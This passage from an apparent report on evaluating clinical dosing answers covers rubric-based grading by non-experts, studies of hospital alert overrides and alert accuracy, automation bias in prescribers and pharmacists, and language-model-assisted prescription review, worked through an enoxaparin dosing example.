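Regulators divide the work in a similar way. NACDS (2026) reports that a Colorado law signed in June allows technicians to do final product verification and other "technical, non-discretionary tasks". The Iowa Legislature's *Technician product verification* (2025) requires barcode scanning, excludes certain drugs and forbids technicians to override the system. Under proposed rules published by the Wisconsin Legislature, technicians must requalify if their accuracy over the previous year falls below 99.8% or if they haven't verified anything for six months. A developer could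 apply the six-month rule to graders who return to dosing questions after a break.

### A research assistant beside a pharmacist

Trained non-experts can make some judgements about whether a dose suits a patient if experts set out the reasoning in advance. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined 93 cases in intensive care in which clinicians had dismissed a computer's warning as inaccurate and gone ahead with the order. A clinical pharmacist and a research assistant who hoped to go into medicine independently read each patient's chart and decided whether the clinician had been right. Both had completed standard training and used criteria fixed beforehand. If they couldn't agree, a physician with expertise in medication safety decided.

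The two reviewers agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. The published confidence interval, 0.84 to 0.90, is narrower than 93 cases would normally give, so these figures may come from a larger set. This kappa is far higher than the median of 0.26 among the 30 physicians who judged whether medical care had caused patients' problems, although the tasks were very different.

The criteria probably explain much of the agreement. Dismissing a kidney warning counted as inappropriate if the patient had impaired kidneys and the prescriber had not adjusted the dose. The criteria included the hospital's own kidney dosing guidelines, so the research assistant didn't have to remember which drugs the kidneys clear. The warning had also already identified the kidneys as the possible problem. A grader reading an AI answer gets no such hint unless the developer provides one.

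High agreement also doesn't show that the criteria were right. If the hospital's guidelines had listed the wrong cut-off for a drug, both reviewers would have made the same mistake. According to the review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, research teams in this field usually have physicians, pharmacists and nurses write the criteria together and revise them until everyone agrees, before anyone applies them to hundreds of charts.

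### Writing the expert's knowledge into a rubric

A rubric for AI answers can do the same job, as the written criteria in HealthBench do. For the 82-year-old woman whose creatinine is 2.0, a pharmacist could write either of these:

- The answer gives 80 mg of enoxaparin once every 24 hours, and no other treatment dose.
- The answer gives a dose that is safe for the patient's kidney function.

Both criteria should fail the twice-daily answer, but a trained non-expert can reliably apply only the first, which requires reading a number and an interval. To apply the second, the grader must know that kidney function affects this drug, estimate the clearance and find the cut-off. The pharmacist does that work once when writing the first criterion, and every grader can then use the result on every model's answer to that question.

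The first criterion works only for this patient, because the answer key becomes wrong if the developer changes her creatinine to 1.0. For a large set of similar questions, the pharmacist could instead write instructions to calculate the clearance with this formula and, if it is below 30, require 1 mg per kg once a day. A trained grader could follow them for any patient on treatment doses, much as the technicians checked chemotherapy calculations.

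A mistake in the rubric is worse than a mistake by one grader. If the pharmacist forgets the factor of 0.85 for women, the key will list "80 mg every 12 hours", and all the graders will agree perfectly while rejecting the right answer and approving the dangerous one. A second expert should work out the key independently before anyone uses it, which takes far less expert time than having two experts grade every answer.

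Graders also need to know what counts as a match. "0.8 mL of the 100 mg/mL solution once a day" matches because it is the same dose, worded differently. An answer that recommends another anticoagulant because of the patient's kidneys fails the criterion, although a physician might prefer it. Graders should be able to mark such answers "unsure" and pass them to an expert, just as a technician in Iowa must not override the system when a barcode doesn't match.

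Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested whether rubrics capture the judgement of the clinicians who write them. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 excerpts from real and synthetic medical visits, to grade an AI system's notes about each visit. Each clinician first chose the best and worst of several notes. A rubric passed only if an AI grader, scoring each note three times, always gave the best note a higher score than the worst.

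Only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed. Some failures may have been early drafts, and sometimes the best and worst notes were nearly equal. One clinician described having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference". Still, experts evidently can't assume that a rubric captures what they mean until someone has tested it. Even clinicians whose rubrics passed could disagree about what made a good note. When Shah and colleagues used two clinicians' rubrics to rank the same ten notes, the rankings agreed only moderately, with a median Kendall's tau between 0.38 and 0.57 depending on the version of the system (1 means identical rankings).

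The study was about record-keeping, not medical advice, and the company that makes the AI system paid for it. Its test is also too easy for dosing, because a rubric that separates the best note from the worst can still miss one dangerous line in a good one. A better trial for the enoxaparin rubric would use three answers that differ only in the dose: 80 mg once a day, 80 mg every 12 hours and 800 mg once a day. If non-experts can't sort them correctly with the rubric, the pharmacist should rewrite the rubric.

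Companies already use non-experts for narrow medical tasks. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), graduates with at least two years' data-labelling experience labelled two medical datasets after a pilot test. They didn't need medical expertise, and they followed guidelines of about 4,500 characters that relied on explicit patterns in the text. At least four annotators chose the same label for 80% of items in one dataset but only 61% in the other, so detailed instructions don't guarantee consistency. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports 95% agreement between eight trained annotators and an AI judge on 3,864 rubric items. This is encouraging, but the annotators and the AI judge could have made the same mistakes, which an expert would have caught.

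### Whole answers or single sentences

A developer must also decide how much text a grader should rate at once. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians grade 300 answers to real patients' questions, 100 each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The graders sometimes rated a whole answer and sometimes rated up to six of its sentences one at a time, with the rest of the answer visible.

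| Judgement | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Does it address the question? | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Does it mention the risks? | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

The sentence column has two figures because Bologna and colleagues scored those ratings in two ways. Agreement on correctness improved when physicians judged single sentences, probably because they could check one claim at a time against what they knew. Agreement on relevance fell because a sentence can look irrelevant on its own but be useful as part of an answer.

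The gain in agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks. It was measured with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters guessing at random would use every category equally often, so it tends to be high when nearly everything is correct. On a yes-or-no scale, two raters who each approved a random 97% of items would get a kappa of about 0.88, even if neither could recognise an error. The physicians rated most sentences correct, so part of the gain may come from having fewer errors to disagree about.

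Rating answers sentence by sentence seemed to reduce a bias towards longer answers. Physicians' answers, the shortest of the three kinds, scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when graders rated them whole and 0.99 when they rated each sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders had mistaken length for accuracy.

Neither method produced good agreement about risks. A missing warning does not appear in any sentence, so graders had to think of what the answer should have said. For example, a grader who read the twice-daily enoxaparin answer one sentence at a time could find nothing to reject. Bologna and colleagues acknowledge that sentence-by-sentence grading can miss errors involving several sentences, such as some dosing errors, and they suggest checklists of risks as one remedy. For enoxaparin, an expert could list kidney function, recent bleeding and other blood thinners, and the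 grader would check the whole answer for each.

Rating every sentence took almost twice as long as rating the whole answer, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three random sentences gave similar overall scores in about the time needed for a whole answer. Sampling suits a developer comparing models, but it is unsafe for approving a particular answer, because if one of six sentences contains the wrong dose, a random three will leave it out half the time.

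### What experts should audit

Rubrics catch only the errors that their authors expected. An answer could give the woman 80 mg once a day, meet every criterion, and still suggest ibuprofen for the pain in her leg, which would raise her risk of bleeding. Somebody has to look for errors that aren't on the list, which is difficult even for experts.

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, asked medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers to check chatbots' answers to health questions for errors, section by section. Other reviewers then ruled on sections where the first readers disagreed or an AI judge had flagged a possible error. Individual first readers had caught only about a fifth of the errors these reviewers confirmed, and the rate was low in all three groups, including the medical professionals.

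The first readers were not asked to look for some of the confirmed errors, such as faulty citations and missing information, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. But the results still suggest that an answer should not count as approved just because an expert skimmed it and raised no objection.

Published sources don't settle every dispute. Cecil and Freedman had medical experts and fact-checkers separately rule on the disputed sections. The fact-checkers had to find published evidence. The two groups agreed on 73% of sections, and when they differed, it was about twice as often the medical experts who saw an error. They may have noticed clinical problems that the published sources didn't cover, or the first readers' comments may have swayed them more. In 12% of their initial judgements, the medical experts said they needed more research.

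A developer could therefore give experts three jobs after the rubric is finished. They would settle the answers that non-experts marked "unsure", recheck a sample of rejected answers for false alarms, and review a sample of approved answers without seeing the rubric or the grades. The last sample should oversample answers about frail patients and dangerous drugs, since a random 5% would contain few serious errors. To estimate the overall error rate from this sample, the developer must give the oversampled answers less weight.

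An expert who finds a problem like the ibuprofen advice should do more than correct that one grade. The expert can add a criterion about painkillers that increase bleeding, and the non-experts can then apply it to all the enoxaparin answers they have already approved.

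## What happens when software flags prescribing errors

Software can apply a rule about painkillers and bleeding without a person's help. Hospitals have built many such rules into their drug-ordering software, which warns clinicians when an order breaks one. Clinicians dismiss most of these warnings, often for good reason, but they also dismiss some important ones.

### From order to warning

Suppose a physician orders 80 mg of enoxaparin every 12 hours for the 82-year-old woman. The software takes the drug, dose and schedule from the order, and her age, weight, sex and latest creatinine from her record. One of its rules applies to anyone with a creatinine clearance below 30 who is due to get a treatment dose more than once a day. The program calculates her clearance as 27, so it displays an alert recommending 80 mg once a day. The physician can change the order or override the alert. Some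 systems also offer a list of reasons for overriding.

An alert's usefulness depends on its rule and its data. A kidney-function alert on every enoxaparin order would catch this error, but it would also interrupt physicians treating patients with healthy kidneys. An old creatinine result could make the calculation too high or too low. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks anticoagulant orders at three Korean hospitals. In pilot tests, 12.6% of the software's 667 alerts were technically wrong, for reasons including outdated laboratory results and miscalculated treatment lengths.

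### Why most alerts can be false

Most of the careful judge's flags in the earlier example were false because errors were rare, and the same happens with software. If 1% of orders are wrong, a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% raises 90 true alerts and 990 false ones per 10,000 orders, so only about 8% of its alerts are true. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value:

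share of alerts that are true = base rate × detection rate / share flagged

| Detector and orders | True alerts per 10,000 orders | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 10% false alarms, 1% of orders wrong | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Same, but 100% detection | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| Same, but 1% false alarms | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Same, but 34% of orders wrong | 3,060 | 660 | 82% |

Perfect detection would hardly raise the share of alerts that are true, but cutting false alarms to 1% would raise it to nearly half. The last row is less far-fetched than it looks, because research cited by Jeong and colleagues found errors in up to 34% of prescriptions for enoxaparin and related drugs.

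Their own results also show that the share of alerts that are true depends on how common errors are. At the hospital that developed the software, two or more pharmacists reviewed all 466 anticoagulant prescriptions from two days and found 12 that needed correcting. The software had flagged all 12, plus 76 others, so 13.6% of its alerts were true. At a second hospital, it flagged more of the correct prescriptions (26%, compared with 17%), but 26.5% of its alerts were true because errors were more common there (8.5% of prescriptions, compared with 2.6%). The share of true alerts therefore can't show which of two detectors is better unless both check the same orders.

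All 88 alerts at the first hospital were technically correct, meaning that the data were right and met the rule's conditions. Such an alert can still be irrelevant to the patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warning that two blood pressure drugs, candesartan and spironolactone, can together raise potassium. The warning is accurate, but it needs no action if the patient's potassium is normal.

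Bauer and colleagues studied 160 patients at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, which had already limited the checks its software ran. Of 19 kinds of check, the hospital let four interrupt the prescriber, showed three only on request and turned off the other 12. The system still produced 1,799 alerts, 33 of them about enoxaparin and the kidneys. Pharmacists assessed 647 alerts, mainly those the software classed as severe. They judged the content of 83% to be correct, but only 105 (16%) to be relevant to the patient. Alerts about kidney function and duplicate prescriptions were relevant most often, and none of the allergy alerts were relevant.

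### Which alerts clinicians override

Prescribers at a 793-bed teaching hospital overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years. Reviewers who checked a range of alert types against fixed criteria judged about 60% of overrides appropriate. They judged 98% of overrides appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts, but only 2.2% for kidney-related alerts, which recommended a different drug.

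A later study seems to contradict the kidney result. *Renal medication-related clinical decision support (CDS) alerts and overrides* (Shah, Amato and Garlo, 2021) examined a year of kidney alerts after a hospital installed a commercial record system. Clinicians overrode all 37,100 alerts that recommended a dose change and all 5,095 that recommended avoiding a drug. Two reviewers assessed 300 overrides of each type and found that 90.5% of the dose-change overrides and 76.5% of the drug-avoidance overrides were appropriate.

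The most likely explanation is that the alerts had become worse. Only 12.5% of the dose-change alerts and 29.6% of the "avoid" alerts were appropriate, so a clinician who dismissed one was usually right. Earlier research on an older system had found kidney alerts to be the most beneficial kind. According to EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates*, the researchers suspected that the commercial alerts did worse than the hospital's home-built ones would have because the commercial alerts didn't calculate kidney function, adjust the dose or suggest alternatives.

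Other studies fit this explanation. The first row below comes from Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, and the two rows on intensive care come from the review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

| Kidney alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
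| Outpatients, 2009–2011 | 78% | 29% |
| Intensive care, 2009–2011 | 74% | 27% |
| Intensive care, 2016–2017 | 97% | 88% |
| Inpatients, dose change, 2017–2018 | 100% | 90.5% |
| Inpatients, avoid drug, 2017–2018 | 100% | 76.5% |

In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) found far higher rates of both alerts and overrides with a commercial system than with the older one.

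The early and late studies have more similar results for the alerts that were correct. In the year when clinicians overrode every alert, 9.5% of dose-change overrides were inappropriate, and 12.5% of dose-change alerts were correct. If an override can only be inappropriate when the alert is correct, clinicians wrongly dismissed about three quarters of the correct alerts. The same calculation for the "avoid" alerts gives 79%. At these rates, clinicians would have wrongly dismissed about 4,700 alerts of both kinds over the whole year. Only about one in six overrides in the two samples was inappropriate, but inappropriate overrides caused four of the five cases of drug harm that the reviewers found.

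Allergy alerts are at the other extreme. *A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts* (Slight, Beeler and Seger, 2016) analysed more than 150,000 of them. Clinicians overrode 81% of those for hospital patients and 77% of those for outpatients, and reviewers judged over 96% of the overrides appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. Some allergy alerts come from careless records. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* describes a seafood allergy recorded as an iodine allergy, which led the software to flag amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine. Clinicians corrected the allergy list after only one of the 48 allergy alerts they overrode as inaccurate, so the same false warnings could return at the next order.

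### From override to harm

An inappropriate override may not harm the patient. In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020) tracked what happened to patients after overrides. Prescribers had overridden 95.7% of 16,011 alerts about dangerous drug combinations. Reviewers read the charts for all 193 overrides in the most severe category and for a sample of 371 others. They judged only one of the 193 appropriate, compared with 68.7% of the others. The published overall figure of 45.4% appropriate gives the most severe category far more weight than it had in practice. Weighting each group by its actual size raises the figure to about 68%.

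Patients received the drug after 423 of the overrides in the sample, and reviewers found 29 cases of harm. The rate was 9.4% after inappropriate overrides and 4.3% after appropriate ones. If the inappropriate overrides caused the whole difference, there would be about one additional injury for every 20 of them. This estimate is rough because there were few injuries and the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. Some patients were harmed even after appropriate overrides, since a drug can injure someone even when giving it was the best choice, so harm after an override doesn't prove the prescriber was wrong.

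Wong and colleagues found no harm in 43 overrides of alerts about drug combinations that patients should never receive, but the sample is too small to be reassuring. If one such override in 20 caused harm, a sample of 43 would still include no harmful overrides about one time in nine.

### What an override does and doesn't reveal

Even careful clinicians can have high override rates. A perfect clinician using the first detector in the table of examples would accept all 90 true alerts and override all 990 false ones, an override rate of 92%. A colleague who overrides every alert without reading it would have a rate of 100%, only eight points higher, but would miss every error the software found.

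Comparing how often clinicians override true and false alerts is more informative. Edrees and colleagues come close to this comparison, because nearly all the overrides in their most severe category were inappropriate. Prescribers overrode 87% of those alerts and 96% of the others, so the severity of the interaction made little difference to how often they overrode an alert. This pattern fits alert fatigue, in which people who see many useless warnings stop paying attention to warnings in general, but it doesn't prove it, since some prescribers may have read the alert and disagreed with it.

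Overrides are poor labels for training or tuning a detector because they can mean several things. The alert may be false, the prescriber may not have read it, or the prescriber may agree with it and plan to manage the risk another way. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons for overriding, and reviewers often accept it as appropriate, although a prescriber who gives that reason concedes that the risk is real. Acceptances are ambiguous too, because a clinician may accept a false alert by relying on the software instead of checking (automation bias).

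Asking prescribers why they overrode an alert doesn't fully solve the problem. In the intensive care units in the "Inaccurate warning" study, prescribers could choose that phrase as their reason, but only 22 of 493 ever did, for 1% of overrides. Reviewers examined 93 of those overrides and agreed with the prescriber in 66%. They agreed on 40 of the 48 allergy alerts and 21 of the 30 dose alerts, but on none of the 15 interaction alerts.

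A filter that learns from overrides would copy these mistakes. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that such filters may perpetuate poor clinical decisions. A filter trained on responses from the hospital where clinicians overrode every kidney alert would have learned to hide all 42,195 alerts, including roughly 6,100 that had fired correctly.

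Despite these faults, alerts seem to improve prescribing. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, and 58 of them reported better prescribing. Only ten studies reported on patients' health, and seven of those found a benefit. These counts don't show how large the benefits were. Alerts can help even if clinicians override most of them. With the first detector, a clinician who acted on just a third of the true alerts would still correct 30 errors per 10,000 orders.

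### Can filtering cut alerts without losing errors?

The number of errors that an alert system prevents depends on both the software and its users:

share of errors corrected = detection rate × share of true alerts acted on

If the software detects 90% of errors and clinicians act on a quarter of the true alerts, they correct 22.5% of errors. Suppose a filter removes most of the false alerts and a tenth of the true ones, lowering the detection rate to 81%. If clinicians then act on half of the remaining true alerts, they correct about 40% of errors. A filter can therefore miss more errors and still make patients safer, but only if clinicians act on a larger share of the remaining alerts.

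A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, published in 2024, suggests that removing useless drug interaction alerts can reduce high-risk prescribing. The units switched in random order to software that warned only about drug combinations posing a high risk to intensive care patients. After adjustment for differences between patients, the number of high-risk combinations that patients received fell by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Four of the units had not used interaction alerts before, so some of the improvement may have come from adding alerts rather than removing useless ones.

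Evidence on machine-learned alerts is weaker, mostly because it doesn't show how many dangerous orders passed without an alert. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that MedAware, a system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, generated nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules, and that its alerts were five times more clinically relevant. If that means the share of relevant alerts rose fivefold, MedAware raised only about a twentieth as many relevant alerts as the older rules. It may have found different and more serious problems, since the existing software in a Boston study would not have raised 68% of MedAware's alerts. MedAware's alerts also led to over eight times as many prescribing changes.

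Jeong and colleagues looked for missed errors and found none. The software caught all 12 errors at the development hospital, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. Later tests on past prescriptions at two other hospitals are stronger evidence, since it caught all 104 errors there. However, it did this by flagging 19% to 32% of prescriptions, depending on the hospital. Its machine-learning component couldn't reduce the number of alerts, because the system kept every alert raised by a rule and used the learned model only to add more.

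The Korean system sends its alerts to pharmacists, who decide which ones to raise with the prescriber. Jeong and colleagues cite a similar arrangement for software called PharmaCheck, in which screening by pharmacists raised the share of true alerts from 20% to 71%. This screening spares the prescriber most of the false alerts, but the pharmacists still have to read them.

Language models can also write alerts. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a tool that does this in a randomised trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, read the patient's record as the clinician filled it in and showed a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a report on the same tool, explains that the designers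 had it run in the background to serve as a safety net without adding to clinicians' mental load.

A panel of six physicians reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of it definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The share of true alerts may differ, because the advice could be good even if the clinician's original plan wasn't wrong. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel considered 716 of their 1,000 decisions unjustified. In at least 484 of those 716 cases, the clinician had followed at least some of the advice, so the panel probably often thought that clinicians had followed too little of it.

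Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), which is consistent with a modest benefit or no benefit. Documented treatment plans were better with the tool, but correct use of antibiotics didn't differ significantly. The review of red alerts didn't cover errors that the model had marked green, so the model's detection rate is unknown.

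### Flags on a model's own answers

A developer can run the same kind of software on a chatbot's dosing answers, to warn a human reviewer or to block an answer. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* (2026) tested blocking. An AI judge checked answers to patients' questions about preparing for a colonoscopy, and a filter replaced each answer the judge flagged as wrong with advice to ask a healthcare provider.

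| Model answering | Wrong answers before filter | After filter | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 80 of 251 | 27 | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 of 237 | 29 | 44% |
| o3 | 15 of 231 | 12 | 20% |

The filter removed a smaller share of errors from the more accurate models, perhaps because their remaining mistakes were harder to spot. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter tested on an older model will work as well on a newer one. The researchers also didn't penalise the filter for blocking correct answers. They warn that the filter would probably be counterproductive if it kept sending patients to a provider with questions that the instructions already answered.

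The hospital studies suggest measuring the share of true flags separately for each type of error. Suppose a program raises 40 flags for doses far outside the usual range, 36 of them true, and 400 flags for kidney problems, 32 of them true. Overall, 15% of the flags are true, but the rate is 90% for the dose flags and 8% for the kidney flags. Reviewers who see all the flags in one list may start to ignore the dose flags too. But if the developer switches off the kidney flags because reviewers keep dismissing them, the program will no longer catch 32 of the 68 errors it found.

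A narrower kidney rule could remove many of the false flags. For enoxaparin, the program could calculate creatinine clearance from the question and flag the answer only if clearance is below 30 mL/min and the answer still recommends the twice-daily schedule. A separate flag could cover answers that give a treatment dose without asking for a missing creatinine level. For each type of flag, an expert should judge a random sample against criteria fixed beforehand, without seeing whether other reviewers accepted the flags. If 20 out of 100 sampled flags are correct, the share of all flags of that type that are correct is probably between 12% and 28%.

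Even good flags don't replace the experts' audit of approved answers. In the Erlangen study, pharmacists made 244 interventions to correct or improve patients' treatment, and 158 of them (65%) concerned problems they found without an alert.

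## How a tool's verdict changes the human reviewer's judgement

The Erlangen pharmacists found those 158 problems because they kept looking when the software raised no alert. A reviewer who relies on a tool instead of checking, which is called automation bias, can overlook an error that the tool missed or reject a correct prescription because the tool flagged it.

### Students with good alerts, bad alerts and none

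Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of mistake. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictitious patients on simulated hospital software. Each case listed three or eight medicines to prescribe, including one that was clearly unsafe for that patient, sometimes because of its dose. The students were supposed to leave that one out.

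Every student did three cases without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect ones. Correct alerts flagged only the unsafe medicine. In the cases with incorrect alerts, the software flagged a safe medicine and raised no alert for the unsafe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against the software's built-in drug reference.

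| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students caught about half of the errors without alerts but fewer than a quarter with incorrect alerts, although they could consult the reference in both conditions. Interruptions and longer medicine lists did not clearly change how much they relied on the software.

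These students behaved very differently from the hospital clinicians who overrode nearly every kidney alert. The students had seen few alerts, had little prescribing experience and had just heard that the software was accurate. But they also had trouble recognising correct alerts, and some overrode them, explaining, for example, that the dose was the patient's usual one.

### How often the tool must be right

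These results make it possible to estimate how accurate a tool must be before it does more good than harm. If the tool is right in a share p of cases, students using it will miss this share of the errors:

share missed = p × 8.3% + (1 − p) × 77.8%

They break even when this equals the 49.1% that they miss without a tool:

p = (77.8 − 49.1) / (77.8 − 8.3) ≈ 41%

The same calculation for safe medicines wrongly withheld gives (64.3 − 7.4) / (64.3 − 5.3), or about 96%. If both mistakes count equally, the tool must be right in about 67% of cases.

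The thresholds differ so much because unaided students missed half of the errors but seldom rejected a safe medicine. Even a mediocre tool could help them find more errors, but hardly any tool could reduce their false alarms, and a bad one could add many. If a missed error counts ten times as much as a wrongly withheld medicine, the combined threshold falls to about 46%.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. The incorrect tool always missed an error and raised a false alarm in the same case, whereas a real tool may miss an error without raising a false alarm. Students who saw the false alert may have taken it for the problem and stopped looking, so a missing alert alone might do less harm. Every case also contained exactly one unsafe medicine, but if most answers are correct, a real tool has many more chances to raise false alarms than to miss errors.

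The formula also holds only if people rely on a tool equally whatever its accuracy. In the experiment, the tool was wrong in half of the cases where students had it. Lyell and colleagues cite research showing that people rely more on highly accurate automation, so students might miss more than 77.8% of the errors that a better tool overlooks. The experiment also tested students rather than pharmacists, who should catch more errors unaided and therefore have less to gain from a tool.

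If the two failures had the same effects separately, a tool would meet the thresholds with a detection rate above 41% and a false alarm rate below about 4%. If the students used a tool as good as the careful judge in the earlier example, which detects 80% of errors and flags 4% of correct items, their own detection rate would rise from 51% to 78% despite automation bias, with almost no change in false alarms. Without that bias, they would check unflagged medicines as well as they did without a tool and catch 84% of errors.

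### Pharmacists checking pills with AI help

Qualified pharmacists seem to resist wrong advice better, at least on a simple visual task. In a randomised trial reported in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 US pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference pictures of the prescribed pills. Each pharmacist judged 100 bottles alone and 100 with help from an image-recognition program. For half of the pharmacists, the program showed only whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The others also saw a chart of how certain the program was.

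The figures below are the shares of correct decisions:

| Bottle and AI advice | No AI | AI without certainty | AI with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Pharmacists followed the program in 14% to 19% of their decisions when it wrongly rejected a drug, while students followed it in 64% of their decisions after a false alert. The pharmacists had more experience, but they could also check the advice more easily because both pictures were in front of them.

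Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists from approving the wrong drug, but the evidence is very thin. It comes from only two of the 100 bottles, so the 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. The certainty chart also seems to have made pharmacists stricter in general. They rejected 5.9% of the right drugs that the program had approved, compared with 0.8% without the chart. Over all 100 bottles, pharmacists with the chart caught about 95% of wrong drugs, compared with 91% without it, but they also rejected about 8% of right drugs, compared with 5%.

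Pharmacists with the chart decided faster than those without it. The simpler display saved no time compared with working alone. However, the chart group was seven years younger on average, and pharmacists judged different bottles alone than they did with AI help.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports eye-tracking data from the same trial. With the simpler display, pharmacists looked at the program's advice before either picture in 42% of cases, which primed their own check. They still looked at the filled bottle about as often as they did without AI. When the advice was wrong, they looked at the bottle longer (a median of 1.30 seconds versus 0.81), so they may often have noticed that something didn't fit.

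The program is normally right about 98% of the time. To see how pharmacists handled its mistakes, the researchers chose enough difficult pictures to lower its accuracy to 79%. Mistakes would be much rarer in a pharmacy, so pharmacists might be less prepared for them.

### Reviewing prescriptions with a language model

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to judging dosing answers. Two junior pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital reviewed 213 prescriptions, 62 of which senior colleagues had judged inappropriate. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked alone and the other saw warnings from Qwen3-14B, a small language model supplied with the drugs' package inserts.

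| | Alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions detected | 34 of 62 (55%) | 61 of 62 (98%) |
| Dosing errors detected | 5 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Correct prescriptions flagged | 9 of 151 (6%) | 5 of 151 (3%) |
| Average time per prescription | 2.33 minutes | 1.12 minutes |

On its own, the model flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and 15 correct ones. The pharmacists dismissed ten of these 15 warnings and accepted five, although the senior pharmacists later decided that three of the five were right. The pharmacists also dismissed one true warning.

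The more dangerous failure is a pharmacist overlooking an error that the model also missed. The study could not test for this because the model missed no errors. Judging by the figures, the pharmacists flagged none of the 136 prescriptions that the model had passed. They were right each time, but the result would have been the same if they had stopped checking unflagged prescriptions. Halving the review time is a clear gain only if the model continues to miss almost no errors. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may neglect unflagged prescriptions, and recommend regular audits of these prescriptions.

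In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), six pharmacists in Singapore looked for 91 planted problems in 40 complicated fictitious cases, with and without advice from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now well out of date. They correctly identified 61% of the problems with the advice and 46% without it, but the differences between pharmacists, model and combination were not statistically significant. On problems with the dosage regimen, the pharmacists scored lower with the advice (43%) than without it (52%).

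With so few pharmacists, the fall could be due to chance. The two studies also tested different kinds of dosing judgement. In the Shanghai study, the model compared doses with the ranges in the package inserts and had no information about kidney function, so its task was close to a matching check. In the Singapore cases, the dose, frequency or duration often needed adjusting to the patient, and 16 of the 40 patients had moderate to severe kidney disease. The 82-year-old woman on enoxaparin would fit much better among the Singapore cases, so we can infer little about her case from Liu and colleagues' perfect score on 11 dosing errors.

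### Rechecking what software has approved

A program's approval can have the same effect as a missing alert. After the Chinese centre that prepares intravenous drugs reorganised its pharmacists' work, they found four times as many improper prescriptions among those the software had approved. The same pharmacists worked there in both periods, so the earlier misses were probably not all due to lack of knowledge. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* attributes them to outdated software, too little time and too much reliance on the software.

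Under the new arrangement, doctors had to submit most prescriptions the day before, which gave pharmacists more time, and staff regularly updated the software. Better software should have left fewer errors for the pharmacists to find, so the increase more likely came from the extra time and attention. Flags for the wrong frequency, the fault in the twice-daily enoxaparin answer, rose from 2 to 45. But the study can't show how much of the improvement came from relying less on the software, because the centre changed many things at once and nobody independently counted the errors in either period.

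### Training and experience

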